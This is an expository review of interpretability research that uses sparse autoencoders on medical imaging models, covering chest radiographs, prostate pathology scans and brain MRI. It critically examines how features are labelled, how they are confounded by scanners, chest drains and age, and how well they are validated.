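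Most of the evidence for SAE-Rad is about the quality of the reports it generates, not the accuracy of individual labels. SAE-Rad scored 37.2 on one measure of factual agreement with the original reports, compared with 36.9 for the earlier system CheXagent and 30.0 for copying the report of the most similar training image. A radiologist who didn't know which system had written each report edited or deleted 76% of SAE-Rad's sentences, 84% of CheXagent's and 80% of the copied ones. Three of SAE-Rad's edited sentences had errors with significant clinical impact, compared with eight of CheXagent's and five of the copied ones. With one radiologist and ten radiographs, these differences in edits and errors could easily be due to chance.

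Good reports wouldn't prove that the labels were right either. If SAE-Rad reported a collapsed lung whenever the drain feature was active, it would be correct 80% of the time in the invented dataset. Claude can also correct for bad labels, because its prompt warns that some may be wrong. The prompt often includes the reason for the scan and earlier reports on the same patient, which can help too. In a test on 60 radiographs, adding the reason and the earlier reports raised the agreement score from 32.7 to 38.5.

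The researchers tested two features more directly, one for pacemakers and one for enlarged hearts. When they changed each feature's activation and used an image generator to draw the result, the pacemaker or enlarged heart appeared or disappeared as expected. This is better evidence for those two labels, but the researchers chose both features by looking at their top images, so these two are probably among the clearest of the 49,152 features.

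### Scoring the features of MAIRA-2

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, scored labels individually. They studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft Research model that writes the findings section of a report from a chest radiograph and any earlier image or patient notes. Their SAE has 16,384 features, and they labelled and scored 99.5% of them. GPT-4o wrote the labels from text alone, with a placeholder for each image, because other researchers had questioned how well models in its family understand chest radiographs.

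For each feature, GPT-4o read 50 examples, half from the top tenth of the feature's activations and half on which the feature was inactive. GPT-4o then used the label to classify up to 200 examples from other patients, half from the top fifth of activations and half on which the feature was inactive. The researchers scored these classifications with F1.

Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5. The researchers treat 0.5 as the score for guessing. A judge who flips a coin would score 0.5, but one who said yes to every example would score 0.67, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so some labels with scores above 0.5 may be useless too.

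Recall was consistently higher than precision, which suggests that the labels were too broad. GPT-4o gave 17 features the label "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", and they scored 0.50. That label would fit a large share of the reports in the dataset, including many for which a given feature is inactive.

The 1.8% figure may understate how many features have a clear meaning. The labeller couldn't see the images, and the researchers found they had accidentally reversed the sizes of the SAE's nested groups of features, which seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable. The figure is also hard to compare with results from other studies, because most of them score only a selection of features.

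Bouzid and colleagues found that examples from the top tenth gave marginally better labels than examples from every level of activation. But they tested the labels only on examples from the top fifth, so a label could score well without accounting for weaker activations. The labels that Paulo and colleagues wrote from top examples often didn't account for them.

The text-only method also makes it hard to tell whether a feature responds to an image or to words about it. One feature is labeled "Presence of atelectasis in imaging findings" (atelectasis is the partial collapse of a lung) and another "Mentions and descriptions of atelectasis". Both scored 0.88, but we can't tell from the scores whether either feature would activate on an image of atelectasis before the word appeared in the text. Some clear features are purely about wording, such as one for the word "however". Giving GPT-4o the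 findings section in place of the image didn't increase the number of interpretable features, possibly because many examples already contained part of that section.

Chest drains appear again in one of the best labels, "Detecting changes post chest tube removal, particularly pneumothorax assessment", which belongs to a feature with a score of 0.86. After removing a tube, doctors check whether the lung has collapsed again, so the two subjects often appear in the same report. The feature might respond to either one or to both. Reports that mention only one of the two would help to separate these possibilities, but random inactive examples would rarely include such reports.

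### Changing the features' activations

Bouzid and colleagues then tested whether the features affected MAIRA-2's reports in ways that fit their labels. They chose 67 features, mostly with scores above 0.85, and added each feature's direction to the model's activations at every token while it wrote reports for 7,906 studies. A language model compared the new reports with the originals and scored both the changes that matched the label and those that didn't.

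In 11.3% of reports, the best feature produced changes that all matched its label, which describes clear lungs. In one case, it replaced a warning about possible pneumonia with a statement that the lungs were clear. A feature for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) produced both matching and unrelated changes in 27.4% of reports. Across all the features, about 35% of reports didn't change, and unrelated changes were more common than matching ones.

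Strengthening some features with high-scoring labels almost never had the effect the labels described. For example, the label "Mention of scoliosis in radiological comparisons" scored 0.90 in the detection test. Strengthening its feature changed more than half of the reports in unrelated ways and almost never in the expected way. In the published example, the new report mentions sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease) and surgical wires, but not scoliosis.

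A feature labeled "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery" had a similar problem. In one report, strengthening it added a small pneumothorax and fluid around the left lung, but no mention of a phone call. The researchers count these changes as unrelated to the label. But radiologists phone other doctors about urgent findings, which can include a new pneumothorax, so the feature might partly represent urgency, though one report is too little evidence to tell.

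The labels may still be right about what activates the features, despite these failures. A feature can respond to one thing and promote another, like the business feature that promoted words about war. The researchers also used the same strength for every feature at every token, which may be a poor way to produce a particular finding. And if a report already describes fluid around both lungs, strengthening an effusion feature may correctly leave the report unchanged.

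### Agents that look for misleading features

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, showed a model the top images and asked whether a feature was misleading. They built a training set of 1,152 CheXpert radiographs in which half the patients had both a collapsed lung and a drain, and the other half had neither. A classifier trained on these images could do equally well by detecting either one.

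The researchers trained an SAE with 12,288 features on Rad-DINO's outputs and kept the 120 that best separated the two groups. For each feature, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 the five top radiographs with the active areas marked, but not the drain labels or any statistics about the feature. In one version of the prompt, they explained that every collapsed lung in the training data came with a drain, and asked how clearly the feature marked a tube or line. In the other, they didn't mention drains and asked how likely the feature was to be a spurious cue, meaning something that might accompany a collapsed lung but isn't evidence of one.

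Claude gave 24 features a score of at least 8 out of 10 with the first prompt and 38 with the second, including 18 of those 24. It described several as chest drains crossing the lung. It also identified wires for heart monitoring, a black strip at the edge of the image, and a border with side markers and the words "portable" or "upright", much like the cues that Zech had found eight years earlier.

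To check these verdicts, the researchers used the selected features to rank 600 other radiographs by how strongly they seemed to show a drain or other spurious cue. Within each diagnosis, they compared the top 40% with the bottom 40% and found the main directions in which the network's activations differed. For either prompt, a set of eight directions had an overlap of 0.98 out of 1 with the direction they had calculated from actual drain labels. Eight random directions in the same 768-dimensional space would typically give about 0.10. Taken together, the selected features therefore contained information about drains.

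The researchers then trained the classifier not to rely on these directions, without deleting the features. The classifier gives an image a score of w · z + b, where z is the image's 768 numbers, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. For a single direction v, the simplest version of the method adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ (w · v)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving an image's numbers along v changes its score in proportion to w · v. If w · v is zero, the image can show more or less of the cue along v without affecting the diagnosis.

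The researchers tested the classifier on 100 patients, with 25 in each combination of collapsed lung and drain, and reported its accuracy on the group where it did worst. Ordinary training gave 33.3%, and training on data with all four combinations in equal numbers gave 56.0%. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0% when they used the directions from Claude's verdicts.

That is a clear improvement on 33.3%, but guessing would give 50%. With 25 patients in a group, an accuracy of 56% has a margin of error of about 19 points, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance. The repaired classifier relied less on the drain but was still poor at diagnosing the patients in its worst group.

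Neither check shows whether individual verdicts were right. If Claude had mistaken the edge of a collapsed lung for a tube in a few features, the other features could still have given nearly the same directions. Radiologists could check the verdicts directly, and there is good reason to ask them. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested several models on 432 radiographs that showed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Two of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B, detected none of them, and both fluently described fully inflated lungs in the example image. Both models are much smaller than Claude Opus 5.5, and a drain is usually easier to see than a pneumothorax. But a model has to recognise real signs of a collapsed lung before it can identify which features are spurious.

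The method also depended on drain labels, although Claude never saw them. The researchers used the labels to choose the 600 radiographs, so that half the patients with each diagnosis had a drain, and to tune the method on a separate set of 100 patients. If every available patient with a collapsed lung had been treated with a drain, as in the training set, the ranking would have included no untreated patients to compare with the treated ones.

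## Prostate tissue scanned on two scanners

Anyone who looks for a chest drain in a radiograph can usually see it, but it is harder to tell which machine made an image, because machines leave only small differences in colour, contrast and sharpness. Pathology, the study of disease in tissue samples, is a good field for measuring these differences because a laboratory can scan the same slice of tissue on two machines.

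To prepare a slide, a technician preserves the tissue, cuts a thin slice and stains it, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most other structures pink. Longer staining deepens the colours. A thicker slice contains more layers of cells, so the nuclei overlap and look darker. Scanners also differ in their lenses, cameras and colour processing. All of these differences can change the image even when the disease is the same. According to *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026), a system for finding similar cases may return slides with similar staining instead of similar tissue. A search for a feature's top images could make the same error.

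### The same tissue under both scanners

In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tested for scanner effects directly. They used small round spots of tissue from patients whose prostates had been removed because of cancer. They had images of 8,141 spots from both an Aperio scanner (A) and a 3DHistech scanner (B), and each pair was registered, meaning aligned so that the same position shows the same tissue.

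A pathology model called H0-mini turned each image patch into 768 numbers, and an SAE converted these into 3,840 features. The researchers averaged each feature over the whole spot and trained a linear classifier to predict which scanner had produced the image.

The classifier gives each feature a weight, positive if the feature counts as evidence for scanner B and negative if it counts as evidence for scanner A. The researchers set the features with the highest positive weights to zero. They then trained a second linear classifier on the remaining features to predict whether the patient would relapse within five years of surgery.

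Registered pairs are strong evidence because both images show the same tissue. If one hospital used scanner A and another used scanner B, a feature might be more active on B because of the scanner or because the second hospital treated more advanced cancers. Here, every patient and tumour appears equally often under both scanners, so the classifier can't use differences between patients to identify the scanner.

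Suppose a feature has these activations on three pairs:

| Tissue | Scanner A | Scanner B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded glands | 4.0 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| Scattered glands | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Muscle without glands | 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

The average difference is 3.0, with a standard error of 0.06. If the same six numbers came from six different patients, the standard error would be about 1.5, because the tissue varies so much. The pairs show clearly that the scanner raises the activation by about 3. The feature also responds to tissue, since crowded glands activate it most on either scanner. "Crowded glands" is therefore a reasonable name within one scanner's images, but it is misleading across both, because muscle on scanner B activates the feature more than scattered glands do on scanner A.

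A paired difference doesn't show which part of the scanning process caused it. Scanner B also recorded the spots at 80× magnification instead of 40×, so the cause could be the optics, the colour processing or the way the software resized the images.

### Top images of the two groups of features

Witte and colleagues took the features with the most extreme weights in each classifier and collected their top images from each scanner separately. The scanner-related features often responded to similar or identical regions of tissue on both scanners, although some also responded to the empty background. The relapse-related features mostly responded to coherent tissue structures, and their top images were also similar across scanners.

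The researchers didn't test whether a reader could tell the two groups apart, but it would probably be hard. Activity in the background would be a clue for some scanner-related features. For the others, a reader would see recognisable tissue and name it, as in the example above, where crowded glands come first on both scanners. Searching the two sets of images together might help a little, because the top two images in the example both come from scanner B, but the reader would still have to notice their shared tint or sharpness and suspect that it mattered.

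The paired activations separated the groups better. When Witte and colleagues mapped the features by how their activations changed between scanners, the map closely matched the weights in the scanner classifier. The features with large weights for relapse lay mostly among those with small scanner weights. The researchers conclude that the SAE partly separates information about the scanner from information about relapse.

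### Predicting relapse without the scanner features

The relapse classifier was trained only on scanner A's images. Witte and colleagues tested it on images from both scanners and on four settings that were not in the training data for the SAE or the classifiers. One setting used a spot from another region of the prostate. The other three used different slices of the original tissue. Two of these slices were 1 µm and 10 µm thick, instead of the usual 2.5 µm. The third was stained for 40 minutes in haematoxylin and 10 minutes in eosin, instead of the usual 4 minutes and 1 minute 20 seconds.

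The table gives the AUROC for predicting relapse, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Images | Original 768 numbers | All SAE features | 256 features masked | 3,500 features masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| Scanner B | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| Another region | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| Thin slice | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Thick slice | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
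| Long staining | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
| Average, scanners A and B | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| Average, four unseen settings | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

Even without an SAE, the classifier did about as well on scanner B as on scanner A. A feature can therefore depend heavily on the scanner without making the final prediction worse, perhaps because the shifts in different features cancel out or raise every patient's score equally. Slice thickness and staining seem to have mattered more, although those images cover fewer spots, so the patients also differ.

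Masking 256 features raised the average for the two scanners by only about 0.003. Masking 3,500 raised the average for the unseen settings by 0.013, which Witte and colleagues take as evidence that removing scanner-related features makes predictions more robust. There are several reasons to doubt this explanation:

- The largest gain, 0.022, was for spots from another region of the prostate. These had the same scanner, slice thickness and staining times as the training images, so there was little difference in acquisition to remove.
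- All four unseen settings used scanner A. They test changes in the tissue and its preparation, but not a new scanner.
- The researchers removed features in order from the highest weight down. The 340 that remained after masking 3,500 therefore had the lowest weights, and probably included the strongest evidence for scanner A.
- The improvement wasn't steady. The average for the unseen settings fell to 0.602 with 1,024 features masked before it rose, and 3,500 was the best of the 13 mask sizes on these same images.

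A classifier with 340 inputs is also less likely to overfit than one with 3,840, regardless of which features remain. Masking 3,500 random features would have tested this, but the researchers report random masking only for their robustness index. The differences between classifiers are also small given how few images were tested. The test sets for thin slices, thick slices and long staining each have fewer than 300 images, so the margin of error for a single AUROC is at least 0.06, although comparisons between classifiers on the same images are more precise.

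The robustness index measures whether similar spots tend to share an outcome or a scanner. For each spot, the researchers found the 20 others with the most similar features and calculated

index = (ȳ − 1/Y)/(1/Y) − (d̄ − 1/D)/(1/D)

Here ȳ is the average share of these neighbours with the same relapse outcome, d̄ is the average share from the same setting, and Y and D are the numbers of possible outcomes and settings. Suppose there are two outcomes and two scanners, and 60% of neighbours share the outcome and 90% share the scanner. The index is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If masking reduces the share from the same scanner to 70%, the index rises to 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2.

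The index rose consistently as the researchers masked more scanner-related features, for the two scanners and for all six settings together. Masking random features made little difference until the researchers had masked about 1,000. This is good evidence that the chosen features carried information about the scanner. It is weaker evidence about relapse because, as in the example, the index can rise without any change in how well the features group patients by outcome.

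Some features probably carry both kinds of information. When the researchers instead removed the 3,500 features with the largest weights in either direction, leaving the 340 least useful for identifying the scanner, the AUROC on the validation images fell from 0.715 to 0.688 for scanner A and from 0.710 to 0.687 for scanner B. The removed features had therefore also helped to predict relapse. In the invented example, setting the feature to zero would remove its response to crowded glands along with the effect of the scanner. Subtracting 3.0 from every activation on scanner B would keep that response, but only someone with paired scans would know how much to subtract.

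The study also covers just one collection of prostate tissue, one pathology model and one type of SAE. The researchers used a single pair of scanners to choose which features to mask, and a third scanner might affect different features.

### Pathologists naming features from top tiles

Most studies of pathology models have no repeat scans and rely on experts to recognise what a feature represents. An early example, by Le, Shen and colleagues (2024), related a pathology model's features to cell and tissue structure and to gene expression. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues worked on a much larger scale in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (2026), training an SAE with 40,960 features on more than 120 million image tiles from 32 types of cancer. Two pathologists looked at the tiles that activated a feature most and described the main pattern in standard terms, such as "dense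 lymphocytes" (lymphocytes are a type of immune cell).

Kim and colleagues call top tiles "often insufficient" for this purpose, because important differences in tissue can be subtle. They therefore raised one feature at a time and generated an image of the result, and the pathologists used these images to refine the names.

Two features helped to predict a mutation in the EGFR gene in lung cancer, and the top tiles for both showed "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the openings of glands. When the researchers raised the first feature, the generated images showed more of these glands and more of the tissue around them. Raising the second mainly made the cells lining the glands longer and darker. The researchers say that the top tiles alone didn't reveal this difference. But the generator learned from the same collection of tiles, so it may have added surrounding tissue only because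 that tissue usually accompanies the glands.

Gene expression provides a check on the features' names that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the image. Kim and colleagues compared two features with gene activity at 18,582 points in lymph nodes from four patients with breast cancer. The activation of a feature named for tumour cells correlated at 0.49 with the activity of PIGR, a gene active in epithelial cells, from which these tumours develop. A feature named for a mixture of tumour cells and lymphocytes correlated strongly with a marker of B cells, which are lymphocytes. Because the researchers searched many genes for the best match, some high correlations were likely to occur by chance, but these matches fit the names well.

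Some artefacts are easy to name from top tiles because people can see them. Kim and colleagues found five features for tissue folds, which form when a slice creases on the glass. They trained a tumour classifier on images in which folds appeared mainly in normal tissue, then tested it on images in which folds appeared with tumours. It detected 61% of the tumours. Setting the fold features to zero raised this to 95% without retraining. This is close to a best case, because the researchers created the confound themselves and knew what to look for. The top tiles of a scanner-related feature may contain no visible clue to what it detects.

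A name can also describe a feature's top tile correctly but attribute to that feature a pattern that several features produce together. In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) illustrated features with top tiles showing patterns such as gland formation and keratinisation (the build-up of a tough protein). When they raised a single feature's activation, the generated images often had artefacts or changes unrelated to the pattern. The results were more coherent when they moved all the features towards their values in example tiles. Six pathologists preferred the generated images to those from other methods 91.7% of the time, but they judged how plausible the tissue looked, not whether the features were named correctly.

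### Comparing names from different pathologists

Two experts who agree on a name together might have chosen different names separately. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) tested independent labelling with four pathologists, using an activation atlas, a grid in which each cell combines similar activations and is illustrated with generated images. The pathologists assigned a tissue class to each grid cell or marked it as uncertain. The study then compared labels between pairs of pathologists, leaving out any marked as uncertain. This can make agreement look higher, because the grid cells marked as uncertain are probably the hardest to classify.

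Choosing from a list of classes is also easier than writing a description, so pathologists would probably agree less often on free-text names for SAE features.

*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) avoids differences in wording by choosing names from a fixed bank of concepts. A language model scored how well the explanations matched the known appearance of each type of cancer, and its scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.87. Scoring with a language model can make evaluation much cheaper, but an explanation that matches the cancer's known appearance would score well even if the classifier had relied on staining.

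### Testing names on other hospitals and scanners

In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) named features using pathologists' annotations rather than top tiles. Gleason grading rates prostate cancer by the shapes of its glands, from pattern 3 to the most serious, pattern 5. Three pathologists had outlined structures in the images, such as cribriform glands, which have holes like a sieve. The researchers adjusted an SAE so that a few of its features predicted what share of the pathologists had marked each structure. They named 69 of the SAE's 2,048 features this way.

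The names came from whole annotated images instead of the strongest activations, so they had to account for weak activations and inactive areas too. Their quality still varied. On images not used for naming, 20 of the 24 features named for cribriform glands were more closely associated with those glands than with any other structure. The same was true of only one of the five features named for comedonecrosis, a pattern of dead cells inside a tumour. Most of those five were also among the features named for cords of tumour cells, because the two structures often appear together in the outlines. Confounds can therefore affect even names based on careful annotation.

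The name "cribriform" was reasonably accurate at another hospital. Without retraining, the features with that name identified image patches containing cribriform glands with an AUROC of 0.849. The 95% interval is wide (0.723 to 0.984) because the test had only 31 slides from 21 patients. On patches that all showed pattern 4, where other abnormal glands are the main source of confusion, the AUROC was 0.789. The hospital's data had no labels for the other five structures, so their names remain untested there.

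The grading network also depended on the named features. Setting the features named for a pattern to zero removed 98% of the network's calls for pattern 3, 90% for pattern 5 and 49% for pattern 4. Removing random sets of equally active features changed the number of calls by at most about 31%. About half of the evidence for pattern 4 therefore seems to lie outside the named features.

Zafeiriou and colleagues also had 323 biopsies that the system could grade from Leica, Grundium and Hamamatsu scans. Grades from the Grundium scans agreed closely with those from the Leica scans (a weighted kappa of 0.872), but grades from the Hamamatsu scans agreed less closely (0.741). Three pathologists placed one biopsy in Grade Group 5, the highest. The system also chose Grade Group 5 on the Leica and Grundium scans, but it chose Grade Group 4 on the Hamamatsu scan.

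In areas the network classified as tumour, the named features accounted for 38% of the total activation on the first two scanners and 31% on the Hamamatsu. The scanner therefore seems to affect the features as well as the final grade. Pathologists had graded these biopsies but hadn't outlined the glands, so the results can't show whether a feature named for cribriform glands still activates on them in the Hamamatsu scans. Because the scans are registered, one set of gland outlines would be enough to test the names on all three scanners.

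## Brain and body scans: features that follow age, sex or scan settings

The prostate study could measure the effect of the scanner because two machines had scanned the same tissue. Hospitals rarely scan patients twice just to compare machines, but they record each patient's age, sex and diagnosis, and often the scan settings. Researchers can compare a feature's activations with these records.

The records are especially useful for brain scans, where the top images may reveal very little. Ageing and Alzheimer's disease change the brain in overlapping ways, so a set of shrunken brains could suggest either one. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) studied networks that diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain MRI. According to a later summary in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), these networks used patients' sex and race as shortcuts,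 even though people can't see the cues in the images.

### Adjusting for age

In *GeoSAE*, Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026) used patient records to label features, instead of the images that activated them most. They studied BrainIAC, which Mass General Brigham describes as a model trained and validated on nearly 49,000 brain MRI scans. They trained a separate SAE with 1,536 features on each of BrainIAC's 12 layers, using 13,218 scans of 1,974 people from ADNI, an American study of Alzheimer's disease.

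Alzheimer's disease becomes more common with age, so a feature that follows age will also tend to follow the diagnosis. The researchers say that without an adjustment, nearly every feature appears related to the disease.

They adjusted for age with partial correlation, which measures how closely two variables move together after removing what each shares with a third. They used ranks, so only the order of the values matters. The formula is

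partial correlation = (r_fd − r_fa r_da) / (√(1 − r_fa²) √(1 − r_da²))

where r_fd is the correlation between the feature and the diagnosis, r_fa is the correlation between the feature and age, and r_da is the correlation between the diagnosis and age.

Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.40 with the diagnosis, and both have a correlation of 0.60 with age. Their shared relationship with age accounts for 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, which leaves a numerator of 0.04. The denominator is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the partial correlation is 0.04/0.64, or about 0.06. If the feature had no correlation with age, adjusting for age would raise its correlation with the diagnosis from 0.40 to 0.50.

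### Sorting features into categories

Nerrise and colleagues calculated partial correlations between each feature and eight variables: diagnosis, sex, a gene variant called APOE4 that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and five other conditions, including diabetes and depression. In the ninth layer, 161 features were active at least once, so there were 1,288 tests. About 64 of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and the researchers therefore corrected for the number of tests.

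Each feature got the category of the variable with the strongest significant partial correlation. If there wasn't one, the researchers labelled the feature "aging" if it had a significant ordinary correlation with age, and "non-specific" if it didn't. These are the results for the ninth layer, where the features were best at predicting who would develop the disease:

| Category | All 161 features | 16 most often active |
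|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 7 | 5 |
| Other illness | 13 | 0 |
| Sex, genetic or ageing | 19 | 11 (6 sex, 5 genetic) |
| Non-specific | 122 | 0 |

Without the adjustment, none of the features got the disease label, because each correlated more strongly with age than with the diagnosis. This is compatible with the claim that nearly every feature appears disease-related, since a feature can correlate with both. The 122 non-specific features are harder to reconcile with the claim, because by definition they have no significant correlation with age, so age can't have made them look disease-related. The claim may apply mainly to the features that are active most often.

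A feature can also get the disease label without being strongly related to the disease. In a sample of 1,974 people, any correlation above about 0.04 is significant at the 5% level before correcting for the number of tests. The feature in the example could therefore get the label with a partial correlation of 0.06, which explains less than half a percent of the variation in ranks. A feature with partial correlations of 0.12 with APOE4 and 0.11 with the diagnosis would get the label "genetic", although it is almost as closely related to the diagnosis.

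None of the categories covers the scanner. Nerrise and colleagues checked this separately and found between 11 and 29 features in each layer that were associated with the scanner's manufacturer. These features were concentrated in the last three layers, where predictions of the disease became less accurate. A feature with a disease label could also be associated with the manufacturer.

The same check linked 26 features to the drug memantine and 17 to donepezil. The researchers suggest this fits known effects of Alzheimer's drugs on brain structure. But doctors prescribe both drugs for Alzheimer's disease, so the features may respond to the disease itself, just as a feature for collapsed lungs would correlate with chest drains. If so, many more features carry information about the disease than the seven labeled for it.

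### Prediction and a second group of patients

Nerrise and colleagues also tested whether the labels matched what the features could predict. They used data from 926 people with mild cognitive impairment (memory or thinking problems short of dementia), 343 of whom later developed Alzheimer's disease.

| Information used for the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 16 most often active features | 0.746 |
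| 7 Alzheimer's features | 0.720 |
| Age, sex and APOE4 | 0.643 |
| 16 random features | 0.574 |
| 13 other-illness features | 0.507 |

The seven Alzheimer's features predicted the disease better than age, sex and APOE4 did, so they probably carry some information beyond age. They may still follow age, because the adjustment changed how the researchers chose the labels but not the features' activations.

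The researchers take the low score for the other-illness features as confirmation that the labels separate Alzheimer's disease from other conditions. But 16 random features scored only slightly better. None of the 13 other-illness features is among the 16 most frequently active features, so they may predict poorly because they are rarely active. A fairer comparison would have used random features that are active equally often. The researchers also describe the Alzheimer's features as necessary for the prediction, although removing them lowered the AUROC by only 0.017.

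To test whether the labels held for other people, the researchers applied the same SAE to 1,266 scans from AIBL, an Australian study of ageing. The features' partial correlations with diagnosis were similar in the two studies (r = 0.89), and six features got the disease label, compared with seven in ADNI. This is good evidence that the relationships extend beyond ADNI's participants. They couldn't repeat the prediction test, because only 11 people in AIBL went from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease.

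The scans in the two studies may also be more alike than scans from ordinary hospitals. *Plasma transferrin and hemopexin are associated with altered Aβ uptake* reports that its AIBL participants were scanned with ADNI's own MRI sequence, the set of scanner settings that determines how tissues appear. *The interplay of age, gender and amyloid on brain and cognition* describes AIBL scans from seven Siemens scanners and ADNI scans from 67 sites. Testing the labels on AIBL therefore gives little evidence of whether they hold under new scan settings, although the people are new.

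In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) tested BrainIAC on more varied data by training classifiers to predict a person's sex from its output. Each time, they trained on nine of ten datasets and tested on the remaining one. The average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing would give 0.50. The directions that separated men from women had little in common across datasets, with an average cosine similarity of 0.13.

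An SAE feature has a fixed direction, so a "sex" feature found in ADNI might not follow sex in a very different dataset. But Luu and Tuchinov didn't test SAE features, and many of their scans included the skull, unlike the scans used to train BrainIAC. They also cite a study by Navarro-González and colleagues in which the same 20 people were scanned on eight machines, a comparison similar to the registered prostate pairs. BrainIAC's output in that study was not robust to the change of scanner.

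### What an adjustment can miss or remove

An adjustment for age is only as good as its assumptions about how age affects the feature and the diagnosis. The formula removes a straight-line relationship between ranks, but the real relationship may not be a straight line. In an invented group of patients, half of the oldest 10% have the disease, compared with 5% of everyone else. A feature is active on all of the oldest 10% and on nobody else. It responds only to age, but its correlation with the diagnosis is 0.46, and a partial correlation of 0.41 remains after the adjustment. Comparing patients of the same age with and without the disease would show that the feature has no further connection with the diagnosis.

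Adjusting for age can also hide a real connection. Suppose a feature measures damage from Alzheimer's disease that builds up for many years before diagnosis. The feature would follow age closely, because older people have had more time to accumulate damage. If its correlations were the same as in the first example, the adjusted correlation would again be only 0.06. A researcher can't tell from these correlations alone whether age is misleading them or the disease progresses with age.

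Third, researchers can adjust only for factors that someone recorded. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested whether brain scans reveal the site where they were made. Without using a neural network, Rahbar predicted the site from images shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), with a score of 0.95, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both trained and untrained networks also preserved this information. Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the networks' output left at least 95% of the score. Rahbar notes that unrecorded factors, such as head movement, could explain part of the score.

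If one site treats most of the people with Alzheimer's disease, a feature that follows the site's scanner could get the disease label despite the adjustment for age. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) found signs of this problem in research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The outputs of brain foundation models clustered by site, and training a classifier on two sites together could give lower accuracy than training it on either one alone.

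Also adjusting for the scanner would help but wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) included each scanner's identity in its predictions, but warns that this neither proves the scanner's effects are gone nor separates them from differences between the people at each site.

Removing everything related to the site can do more harm. When Rahbar removed the site directions from all five stages of a network, the overlap between its outlines of brain structures and the reference outlines fell from 0.84 to 0.18. Removing the same number of random directions left the overlap at 0.83, so the directions that carried information about the site also carried information about anatomy.

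### Scoring features by the organs in their top images

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) show that records can also help to score features. They used 1,844 CT and MRI scans of the whole body from ten institutions, cut into 909,873 two-dimensional images. Each image came with 138 recorded fields describing the anatomy shown, the scan settings and the patient. The team trained SAEs on two image models, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3.

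Their monosemanticity score is meant to show whether a feature has a single meaning. For feature f it is

M(f) = C(f) × S(f)

Coherence, C, measures how much the sets of organs in the feature's ten top images overlap. For each pair of images, the researchers divide the number of organs that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If one image shows the liver, spleen and stomach and another shows the liver, spleen and left kidney, they share two of four organs, for a similarity of 0.5. C is the average over all pairs, adjusted for the similarity expected by chance. Specificity, S, is high when a few organs account for most of the organ labels and low when the labels are spread evenly over many organs.

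The score measures how consistently a feature's top images show the same organ. Organs often go with particular scan settings, so a feature that follows a setting could easily get a high score. Suppose one feature responds to brain tissue and another responds to an MRI setting that hospitals use only for heads. If the top ten images for both show only the brain, both features will get the same score and look like brain features. If hospitals used the setting for every part of the body, the second feature would score poorly, although its meaning would be just as clear.

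The recorded scan settings could separate the two features if the dataset includes brain images made with other settings. The score doesn't use the recorded settings.

The score may also be high because the top images come from very few patients. The dataset averages 493 images per scan, and neighbouring images show almost the same organs. The formula allows all ten top images to come from one scan. Taking only one image from each patient would avoid this.

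### Comparison with an untrained model

Wesp and colleagues trained 96 versions of the SAE for each model and for a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. They scored each version by the average of its ten best features, so the results are weak evidence about the thousands of others. The averages ranged from 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3, from 0.036 to 0.394 for BiomedParse and from 0.038 to 0.202 for the untrained copy.

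The researchers say the untrained copy scored well below both trained models. This is true for DINOv3, but the score ranges for BiomedParse and its untrained copy overlap, so some versions of the SAE found no clearer organ features in the trained model than others found in the untrained one.

The difference was clearer when the researchers used the features to identify anatomy. The two trained models' original outputs reached AUROCs of 0.907 and 0.912, and the best SAEs kept at least 90% of these values. SAE features from the untrained copy reached only 0.606 to 0.651. Features of untrained language models had scored well in automated tests, probably because a word, unlike an organ, looks the same every time it appears.

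The comparison is good evidence that the models learned about anatomy in training, but it doesn't show that their features ignore scan settings. Rahbar's networks contained information about the scan site both before and after training, so a trained model can represent organs and settings at the same time.

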